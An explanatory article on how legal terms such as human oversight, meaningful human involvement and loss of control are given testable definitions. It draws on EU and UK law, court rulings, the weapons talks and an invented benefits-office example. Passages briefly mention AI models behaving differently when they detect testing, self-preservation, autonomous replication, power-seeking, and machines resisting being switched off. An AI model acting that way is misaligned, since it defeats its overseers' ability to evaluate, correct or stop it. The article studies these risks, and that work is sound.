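# How legal terms such as human oversight and loss of control over AI are given testable definitions

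## The terms, and what it takes to make them testable

Lawmakers and policy bodies use the terms "human oversight", "meaningful human involvement" and "loss of control" to describe the relation between AI systems and the people responsible for them. Duties now depend on all three terms, but the legal texts mostly don't say how to tell whether one applies in a given office or laboratory. An operational definition would fill that gap by stating what to observe or measure to decide whether a term applies. Regulators, engineers, philosophers and social scientists have proposed many such definitions. These conflict, sometimes over how to measure and more often over what the term means.

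Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can step in. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires it for "high-risk" systems, a class that includes uses such as border control and decisions on public benefits. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use.

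Meaningful human involvement is a term from data-protection law. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a significant decision about a person counts as solely automated, and extra safeguards apply, if no human was meaningfully involved in it. A related term, meaningful human control, comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it means the control that people morally or legally ought to keep over a system's actions.

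Loss of control is when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It is one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess under the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which guides them in meeting the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the other three as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which draws on safety engineering, sets the Code's definition beside one from the International AI Safety Report that reserves the term for cases "with no clear path to regaining control".

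| Term | Where it appears | Does the text define it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | EU AI Act, Article 14 | No. The article lists what the people who oversee a system must be able to do. |
| Meaningful human involvement | UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, section 80 | No. The Act names one factor to weigh and lets ministers settle kinds of case by regulation. |
| Meaningful human control | Debate on autonomous weapons | No agreed definition. |
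| Loss of control | EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI | Yes, in general words, with no threshold. |
| Loss of control | International AI Safety Report | Yes, more narrowly, again with no threshold. |

Writers easily confuse these terms. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a paper that turns the Act's requirements into technical checks, describes Article 14 as requiring "meaningful human control", a phrase the article does not contain. The difference matters because people in the weapons debate use that phrase to make claims about moral responsibility, while Article 14 mostly lists what a reviewer must be able to do.

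### An invented case

In an invented example, a benefits office uses an AI system that recommends refusing 100 claims a week. Twenty of those recommendations are wrong because the claimants are entitled to the money. One officer, who has training and full power to change the outcome, reviews all 100. The officer spends three minutes on each file, or five hours a week, and overrules 8 recommendations, 5 of them wrong and 3 right.

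So 15 people a week still lose money that the law owes them, and 3 others receive money to which they had no right. Without the officer the office would make 20 wrong decisions a week; with the officer it makes 18. (In a real office nobody would have the list of 20. Somebody would have to produce it by working through the files again, slowly.)

Two people can agree on every fact in this case and still disagree about whether the office has human oversight. One who looks at the officer's training and powers will probably say it does, while one who counts the errors that got through may well say it doesn't.

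### From a word to a score

Political scientists have long had this problem with words like "democracy". Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguished four levels between a word and a number. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social-science measurement, adapted the scheme to AI. With the benefits office filled in, the levels run as follows:

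- The background concept is the whole spread of meanings that people attach to the word. For oversight it includes catching errors, being able to stop the machine, having someone who answers for the decision, and giving the claimant the assurance that a person read the file.
- The systematised concept is the meaning that a researcher or regulator picks out and writes down as an explicit definition. One candidate is "the reviewer overrules wrong recommendations and leaves right ones alone".
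- The indicators are the things to observe, together with the procedure for observing them. Here they are the share of wrong recommendations that the officer overrules and the share of right ones that the officer overrules, both checked against a careful second reading of the files.
- The scores are what comes out: 5 of 20, and 3 of 80.

An inspector whose definition was "a trained person with authority reviews every case" would check training records and software permissions, and would give the same office full marks. Both kinds of inspection may soon happen in practice. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) foresees tests for Article 14 ranging from a simple checklist to an experiment on whether the oversight works.

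Wallach and colleagues want people to settle the definition separately from the instrument, partly because different people are competent to argue about each. A benefits claimant can have a good view on what oversight is for without having any view on scoring rules. If nobody writes the definition down, whoever writes the scoring rules still chooses one, and the claimant can't easily see that choice. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) had already argued this about fairness in *Measurement and Fairness*, where they class it as an essentially contested concept, one with several conflicting understandings. On their account, computer scientists' apparent disputes over the best formula for fairness were really disputes over values.

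The term "loss of control" goes through the same stages, which Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) make unusually explicit in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They set out several rival definitions, adopt one in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and then narrow their study to systems that seek power. They draw eight properties to look for from published threat models, including self-preservation and autonomous replication, and grade the studies of each.

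This narrowing excludes cases in which people gradually hand over decisions until nobody can follow what the machines are doing, although the International AI Safety Report counts them as loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a broader definition, which treats control as setting and achieving goals. On that definition, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time, and AI behaviour far below superintelligence can cause it. The choice of definition therefore partly determines whether the risk counts as old or new before anyone runs a test.

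Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) for stereotyping. The benchmarks' makers defined a stereotype only at a high level, so crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding to decide, for instance, whether a true generalisation can be a stereotype.

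*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how common this problem is. The team worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78% defined what they were meant to measure, which is better than the complaint would suggest. But about 48% of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed. Agreement between reviewers who read the same article was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the exact percentages are only moderately reliable.

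### Validity

Validity is the degree to which the evidence from a test supports a claim based on it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) ties validity to the claim, so the same test can be valid for a modest claim and useless for an ambitious one. For example, a high score on Mathematical Olympiad problems is decent evidence that a system can do textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

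Construct validity is whether a test measures the thing it names. Jacobs and Wallach discuss software that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest care needs, but many of the models used care costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care and so had lower costs for the same needs; in one model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. The override rate, meaning the share of recommendations that a reviewer changes, has a similar weakness as a measure of oversight. An officer who overruled eight files at random would have an override rate of 8%, the same as the officer in the invented office, but would on average catch one or two errors instead of five.

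A test has content validity if it covers every part of the concept it is meant to measure. Article 14 lists five abilities a reviewer needs, from understanding the system's limits to stopping it. An inspector who checked only that the override and stop buttons worked would cover two of the five.

External validity is whether a result holds outside the test setting. An officer who knows that an inspector will recheck this afternoon's files is likely to read them more carefully than usual. Similarly, an AI model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested, and Uuk and colleagues consider this possibility when they grade a study.

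Jacobs and Wallach treat content validity as part of construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues keep the two separate. This difference in labels matters less than comparison with an accepted standard, a check that is often missing. Uuk and colleagues leave it out for loss of control because no accepted standard exists. The benefits office is better placed to make this comparison, at least if "oversight" means catching errors, because someone can reread the files and establish which refusals were wrong.

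A measure also has to be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whom a scoring model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Small samples also make results unreliable. An inspector who watched the officer catch 5 of 20 errors in one week could conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, only that the officer's long-run catch rate is between about 9% and 49%.

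### Rules, standards and open texture

Lawyers call a precise test a rule and an open one a standard. A rule fixes in advance what counts, as a speed limit of 50 km/h does. A standard, such as a duty to drive with due care, states an aim and leaves whoever applies it to decide what that aim requires in each case. Rules are easy to apply and help people plan, but they are also easy to circumvent. Standards fit unusual cases better, but people may learn what a standard required of them only after a regulator or court has ruled.

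Effective oversight and meaningful involvement are standards, but both statutes also contain provisions closer to rules. Article 14 generally forbids a deployer (the body that uses the system) to act on a remote biometric identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. For the intelligence services, the UK Act replaces "meaningful" involvement with a test of whether a human being had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. The officer in the invented office would meet that test without opening any files.

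Making a standard testable usually means writing a rule for applying it, and that rule will have uncertain edges too. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general terms in law have an "open texture", meaning a core of settled cases and a fringe of cases that the wording alone does not settle. His example was a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban clearly covers a car, but it is harder to say whether it covers roller skates or a toy car, which whoever wrote it probably never thought about.

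An "opportunity to reject" has the same kind of borderline cases. An officer who has three minutes with a file presumably has that opportunity, but one who has three seconds and a queue waiting may not. A regulator could settle these cases by setting a minimum time per file, such as two minutes. That would bring back the problem of construct validity, since an officer can keep a file open for two minutes without reading it.

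### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and military writers classify systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act on a case until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With humans out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. The benefits officer is in the loop. If the system sent out refusals by itself while the officer watched the totals on a screen and could press a stop button, the officer would be on the loop.

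Usage is loose here too. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* uses "human in the loop" for both a check that an operator can take over at any time and a check that operators can supervise and intervene when necessary. Many writers would call the second "human on the loop". Both labels describe an arrangement without indicating how well it works. In the invented office, 15 wrong refusals a week go out with a human in the loop.

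### The competing views

The main attempts to give these terms a testable meaning differ in what an observer has to examine.

- On one view, oversight exists where the reviewer has the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome.
- A view from moral philosophy ties control to reasons and responsibility: the system's behaviour has to follow the reasons of the relevant people, and some person has to be able to answer for it.
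- Those who go by measured performance count the errors that reviewers catch, and set against them the right outputs that reviewers spoil.
- Computer scientists have proposed formal properties of the machine and its controller, such as whether the machine will let people switch it off.
- For loss of control in particular, some researchers go by severity and persistence, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and how hard the course of harm is to interrupt.
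- Critics of all these definitions would leave the terms open, because a fixed technical definition can take a dispute about values away from courts, legislatures and the people affected.

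## Definition by conditions on the human reviewer

Data-protection regulators and European courts mostly define human involvement by the reviewer's competence, information and authority, and by whether the reviewer actually considers the case before the decision takes effect. Their lists of conditions differ, and most are open-ended. Anyone applying them must also consider what danger the law is meant to prevent.

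This approach has advantages over counting errors. The right belongs to each person, so a claimant whose file nobody opened has a complaint even if the office rarely makes mistakes. An organisation can arrange training, authority and working time before it takes its first decision, and an inspector can check these without knowing which decisions were right. A regulator who judges each case by the law's purpose is also hard to fool with a staged review, whereas an office can tailor its conduct to meet a published number.

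### Article 22 and the 2018 guidelines

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing them a benefit or rejecting their online credit application. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

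Joint guidelines issued by the EU's data-protection authorities in February 2018 reject a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, under which an organisation could avoid the article by having a clerk press "send". An organisation can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies a machine's profiles without influencing the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should look at all the relevant data. The authorities also told organisations to record how much humans take part in a decision, and at what stage.

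Human intervention after a decision does not count as human involvement in making it, so an organisation that offers only a later review is still taking solely automated decisions. Someone who has received such a decision under the contract or consent exceptions can ask for a person to review it, and under the guidelines the reviewer should consider any new information the complainant sends in.

### When a score is already the decision

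The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to interpret Article 22 in a case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and passes the score to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and, in broad terms, how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

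In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. For the third condition, the court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU therefore concluded that a score that plays such a determining role is itself the decision.

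The judges supported this reading by pointing to the article's purpose. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to the applicant. The bank might have to, but it generally wouldn't have the information, leaving her without an explanation from either company.

The CJEU reached its result by asking how strongly the people who received the score relied on it, without looking at the training or powers of the bank's staff. A well-qualified loan officer with full authority might not have changed the result if the officer nearly always refused people with low scores.

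The ruling gives no figure for "almost all cases", though, and a figure would be hard to interpret because the rate of agreement also depends on how often the system is right. In the invented benefits office, 92 of every 100 recommendations to refuse end in refusal, but a perfect reviewer would have refused only 80. If the system were right 99 times in 100, a perfect reviewer would follow it 99 times, and the system's recommendations would look as decisive as SCHUFA's scores. A high rate of agreement is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show why the reviewer agreed.

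It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. The judges were worried about a gap that arose because one company held the information and another took the final step. A benefits office that runs its own system does both, so that argument is weaker there, although the point about a determining role could still apply.

### Symbolic review

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal assessed a human review process in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that employees on a specialist risk team had examined the evidence. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown the employees' role to be much more than symbolic, partly because it hadn't explained their qualifications and knowledge. In the Ola case, the court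 also held that Article 22 covered fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles.

So having a human with a job title was not enough, and the weak evidence counted against Uber rather than the drivers. This matters because drivers can't see how a company's review team works. The GDPR's accountability principle similarly requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. An organisation that wants to rely on its reviewers therefore needs records of who they are, what they know, what they looked at and what they changed.

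A later and much larger case against Uber was simpler on this point. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined the company about €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. The finding rested on the "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French authority that had passed on the drivers' complaint. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* dates the incidents to 2018–2022 and says Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine.

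Uber disputes some of the facts and maintains that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*. If the Dutch authority is right that no human took part, the courts won't need to decide what makes involvement meaningful. Cases like the 2023 one, in which people did look at something, are harder. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, a commentary on the fine, warns businesses that routinely approving a system's recommendations is unlikely to be enough.

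### The UK's test

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) dates its replacement to 5 February 2026. The new Article 22A sets a test of meaningful human involvement, which puts an idea from the European guidelines into the statute.

Failing the test now has milder consequences. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance and sets expectations* reports that the UK regulator describes the old law as a prohibition with exceptions and the new one as a right of challenge with safeguards. An organisation can now usually take solely automated decisions if it informs people about them, lets them make representations, provides human intervention on request and lets them contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records, and for one of the legal grounds for using personal data.

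The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) dated 31 March 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* sets out five criteria for the reviewer. The draft leaves open most of what would show that a reviewer meets them, but an inspector could look for evidence of each one.

- The reviewer assesses the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome. Time stamps would settle most of this, if they show that the review came before the letter to the claimant.
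- The reviewer is able to influence the outcome. An inspector could enter a changed result in the system and see whether it goes through, and could trace what happened to earlier changes.
- The reviewer has discretion and authority to alter the decision. Written powers are evidence of this, as is the treatment of people who have used them. A reviewer who has to ask a manager before every change has little authority of their own.
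- The reviewer has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Course records prove attendance. An examination would be better evidence, if someone can decide what the reviewer ought to know.
- The reviewer takes into account the data and factors behind the decision. Logs can show which documents the reviewer opened and for how long, and written reasons can show that the reviewer used them. Neither is conclusive.

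Reviewers should apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody reviews the cases outside the sample. The ICO also excludes people who only designed the system or entered the data. One of its examples is a bank that uses software to set credit limits and has a person look at an individual case only if the customer complains. The bank's process has no meaningful human involvement, because the person reviews the case only after the decision has been made.

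In the ICO's example of an arrangement that passes, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human-resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. Most people would probably agree that this arrangement passes, because they picture a conscientious manager. The example omits how long the manager looked at the data, what else the manager knew and whether the manager had ever declined to issue a warning.

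The ICO used to pay more attention to how often reviewers agree with the system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) quotes advice that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Such reviewers' decisions might count as solely automated. The advice also said that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. The five criteria of 2026 don't mention either check explicitly, but the ICO calls its list non-exhaustive, and an inspector could consider both under "authority" and "actual impact". Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* finds that the new draft puts more emphasis than before on the reviewer's own capacity.

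The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision comes from profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. The ICO explains that profiling is often complex, which makes it hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge the result. The Act doesn't specify how much weight this factor should carry. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that settle how the test applies to particular kinds of case. They could use this power to stop an abuse, or to approve a review that a court would have called a token gesture.

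The Act also varies in when human involvement must occur. In police work, an authority may withhold the usual safeguards for listed reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement. Human review after the decision is part of the protection in these cases, although under the ICO's general guidance it comes too late to stop a decision from being solely automated.

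The criteria are not yet final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the regulator planned to issue the final guidance over the summer. The ICO does not appear to have published it by early autumn. The guidance is also meant to feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. Mondaq doesn't expect the code to take effect before 2027.

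The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO spoke to 30 employers and concluded that many of those who automate recruitment were probably taking solely automated decisions, often without realising it. The legal test may be too vague to apply, or few people in recruitment may have read the guidance, but 30 conversations aren't enough to tell which.

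### The Dutch guide and California's definition

The Dutch data-protection authority's July 2025 guide to meaningful human intervention gives more space to the reviewer's surroundings. It covers the design of the technology and the organisation of the work as well as the person. A reviewer with full formal powers may still be unable to use them because of time pressure or a confusing screen. Evidence would include the number of files per hour, trials of the interface with real users, and records of what happens to a reviewer who falls behind. An inspector can measure all of these, but someone still has to decide how many files per hour is too many.

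California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, in force since 1 January 2026, are unusual in defining human involvement explicitly. The rules apply where a business uses a system's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these rules.

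The Californian definition is closer to a rule than the European ones. It is also easier to meet in one respect, because it requires a reviewer to know how to use the output, whereas the ICO expects the reviewer to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. A benefits officer who knows what a risk score of 80 means, but not how the system calculates it, might satisfy California's first condition and fail the ICO's fourth. California's second condition is hard to test for the same reason as the ICO's fifth, because "analyse" describes something that happens mostly in the reviewer's head.

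### The AI Act's list

The EU's AI Act divides the conditions for human oversight between two parties. Article 14 binds the provider, the body that develops a high-risk system or has it developed and puts it on the market. Article 26(2) binds the deployer, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither duty applies yet to the benefits office. The EU postponed both in July 2026, and they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

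The table covers the items in the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 14, and Article 26(2). The evidence and verdicts in the last two columns are suggestions, since the Act prescribes neither.

| Provision | What has to be in place | Evidence that would show it | Is a yes-or-no check possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | The reviewer can understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for malfunctions | Questions on known weak spots; a drill with a simulated fault | For the drill, yes; for understanding, only with an agreed pass mark |
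| 14(4)(b) | The reviewer can remain aware of automation bias | Training material, reminders on screen, interviews | No |
| 14(4)(c) | The reviewer can interpret the output correctly | Sample outputs for the reviewer to explain, marked against a key | Largely |
| 14(4)(d) | The reviewer can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | A trial override; written powers; the fate of earlier overrides | For the power, yes; for the freedom to use it, not quite |
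| 14(4)(e) | The reviewer can intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | A test of the stop procedure | Yes, once someone has defined the safe state |
| 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Two logged confirmations, neither made with sight of the other | Yes, apart from competence |
| 26(2) | The deployer assigns people with competence, training, authority and support | Qualifications, written powers, staffing and workload figures | For authority and attendance at training, yes; the rest is a matter of degree |

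The two-person rule in Article 14(5) covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A wrong match probably does the most damage in those settings.

All five items in Article 14(4) concern what the system enables the reviewer to do, and they apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could supply clear displays, a good manual and a working stop button to a deployer whose staff never use them. Article 26(2) partly addresses this by requiring the deployer to choose suitable people and support them. But neither provision expressly requires the reviewer to reach an independent view of each case, whereas the ICO's draft more or less does.

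Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A court that read the Act as the CJEU read Article 22 of the GDPR could therefore hold that a reviewer who approves everything in three seconds doesn't provide effective oversight, even if every item on the list is formally met. The National Law Review similarly describes the oversight that the Act requires as substantive rather than merely procedural. No court has yet had the chance to rule on these duties, and European technical standards may set some of the thresholds for compliance first.

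### Understanding and awareness

An inspector can check most of the items on these lists by examining physical objects or log files, but cannot check understanding and awareness of automation bias this way because both are states of mind.

Understanding comes in degrees. An inspector could ask the benefits officer which claims the system handles badly, what data it lacks, and what its score does and doesn't predict. The answers would show how much the officer understands, but deciding whether that is enough requires a pass mark, and the Act's only standard is the word "properly". The test is also limited by what the provider knows. If the provider has never checked how the system treats claimants with irregular incomes, the officer can't learn about any weakness there from the manual, and the inspector can't include it in the test.

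The ICO's requirement that reviewers understand the system's "logic" is even harder to meet with modern machine learning, because even the developers often can't explain the logic in a way a reviewer could use. A regulator could read the requirement strictly, and few reviewers of such systems would pass, or could require only a general grasp of what goes into the system and what tends to go wrong. The second reading seems more likely, and it would bring the ICO's requirement closer to California's.

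Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Article 14(4)(b) concerns whether the officer can "remain aware" of this tendency, presumably throughout a long run of files. A quiz can establish only whether the officer knows that the tendency exists. Nobody can observe continued awareness directly, and asking the officer about the tendency brings it to mind, at least for a few minutes.

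An inspector might instead slip files with known errors into the queue and see whether the officer catches them. This is a sensible test, but it measures whether the officer over-relies on the system, not whether the officer is aware of that danger. An officer who knows about automation bias can still miss the errors, and one who has never heard of it can catch them all through ordinary diligence. Here the inspector has to use evidence from the rival view, which defines oversight by performance.

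A defender of the legal approach can accept all this and still point out that courts often infer states of mind from circumstances, without measuring them directly, as when they decide whether someone acted dishonestly. Training, workload, written reasons and a history of overrides could together persuade a judge that a reviewer was paying attention. However, two careful judges may disagree, and an organisation can't be sure in advance how a court will decide.

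### The benefits office under the lists

The benefits office does well on the ICO's draft criteria. The officer sees each file, and the 8 overruled recommendations are evidence of influence and authority. The timing also meets the criteria if the letters go out only after the review. The training would need a closer look to establish whether it covered the system's limitations as well as how to operate it.

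The weak point is the three minutes for each claim. That may be enough to take in the relevant data from an application form and two payslips, but it clearly isn't enough for forty pages of medical evidence. None of the lists includes a minimum time, so an inspector who demanded fifteen minutes a file would have to justify the number from the law's purpose alone. Meeting that demand would take the officer 25 hours a week instead of five.

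The office would probably have no trouble with California's definition. The Amsterdam judges might want to know more about the officer's expertise, but it is hard to call the review symbolic when it changes 8 outcomes a week. The SCHUFA ruling is the most difficult precedent for the office, because it is unclear whether 92 refusals in 100 count as "almost all cases". Even so, the office can reasonably argue that its officer takes the decisions.

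Offices with weaker review do fail these conditions. If the officer checked only ten files a week, the ICO would treat the other 90 decisions as solely automated. The office would also fail if the officer read the files after the letters had gone out, or could only pass doubts to a manager who ignored them. An inspector could establish each of these facts in an afternoon without rereading any claims, which is much of the appeal of defining oversight this way.

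But an office that passes still sends out 15 wrong refusals a week, and experiments would have to show whether real reviewers in this position catch more errors than the invented officer. Passing also affects claimants' legal rights, because the safeguards in the UK's Article 22C, including the right to contest the decision and to obtain human intervention, apply only to solely automated decisions. One of the ICO's examples is a system that works out entitlement to a benefit with no human reviewer. Claimants facing that system would have the safeguards, but claimants in the invented office would have to rely on the ordinary appeal routes of benefits law because an officer had spent three minutes on each of their files.

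## Definition by reasons and responsibility

The officer in the invented benefits office meets most of the legal conditions for a reviewer, but has only three minutes for each file, so it would be hard to blame that officer for the 15 wrong refusals that go out each week. Some philosophers and engineers include fair responsibility in the definition of control. On their view, people control a system in the sense that matters when its behaviour responds to human reasons and somebody can fairly be held responsible for it. The view grew out of a dispute about weapons, where it is called meaningful human control.

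### The weapons talks

The British campaign group Article 36 popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on UK policy, which called for such control over individual attacks. (The group is named after a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, not an article of the EU AI Act.) In 2014 the member states of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The person who activates one may not know precisely what, when or where it will strike (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

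Campaigners chose the word "meaningful" because they thought a rule that only required an operator somewhere in the process would be too easy to satisfy. Operators have little time and partial information, and according to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, they tend to accept passively what an automated system offers. But nobody had said what would make control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argued that without a detailed theory, neither regulators nor designers could derive specific rules from the principle.

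The United States preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgment. American officials told the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually.

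An inspector would need different evidence for each wording. Judgment can be complete before launch, so the inspector would examine the orders, the planning and the commander's training. To establish control over individual attacks, the inspector would also have to find out whether anything the weapon did after launch still depended on a person.

Drafts that the UN's group of governmental experts negotiated in 2024 and 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Such loose wording probably helps states to agree, but it contains no threshold. The group's 2023 report was more specific about means, naming limits on target types and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, all of which an inspector could compare with a weapon's settings.

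The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Seven states, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding text, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and any of the 128 members can block a decision, as The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) explains. The weapons talks are therefore unlikely to supply a binding definition of human control before 2028.

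### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their definition from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was their own and would have responded to strong reasons for acting otherwise. A man with severe agoraphobia who sees someone in danger on the street may recognise every reason to go out and help but be unable to. His behaviour doesn't respond to his reasons, so he isn't to blame for staying inside. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions to people who act through machines.

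The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. It concerns how the system would behave if things were different, an idea borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A targeting system tracks the presence of children if it would report children when they were there and would not report them when they weren't. It must also track what the people behind it would want done about that fact, and change its behaviour when their reasons change.

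A good record is therefore not enough. In one of their examples, an image classifier correctly labels photographs of wolves and huskies, but by detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures in its training data had snow in the background. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Responsibility can rest on an earlier choice. A drunk driver who could not steer properly is still responsible for the crash because they chose to drink before driving.

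A system can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, a weapon might respond well to the reasons for and against each attack in a particular operation. Its programmers know its limits but assume that deciding where to use it is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training. The weapon satisfies tracking, at least in that operation, but fails tracing because no one both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. If an engineer knew that the wolf classifier relied on snow to identify wolves, used it anyway and accepted the blame, the classifier would satisfy tracing but not tracking.

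Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Designers, legislators and others far from the scene can supply the reasons, and changing the surroundings can help as much as changing the machine. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it drives in a separate lane.

The definition also allows some bad outcomes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that an unlawful attack meets both conditions if a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and it does what the commander wants. They accept this because they intended to define control, and someone in control can do wrong. A legislator who wants oversight to protect people's rights, as the EU did in Article 14, would therefore have to add to the definition.

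### Four properties for engineers

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turned tracking and tracing into four properties that a design team could work on. These properties apply to the whole system of people and machines, and one worked example is software that scores video interviews with job applicants.

- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", and stays inside it. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive. The team would add the situations in which a system ought or ought not to operate.
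- The people and the AI have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. In hiring, applicants, employers and software should mean roughly the same thing by "teamwork".
- People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver with the legal right to take over a car lacks the ability if the car gives warning only at the last second.
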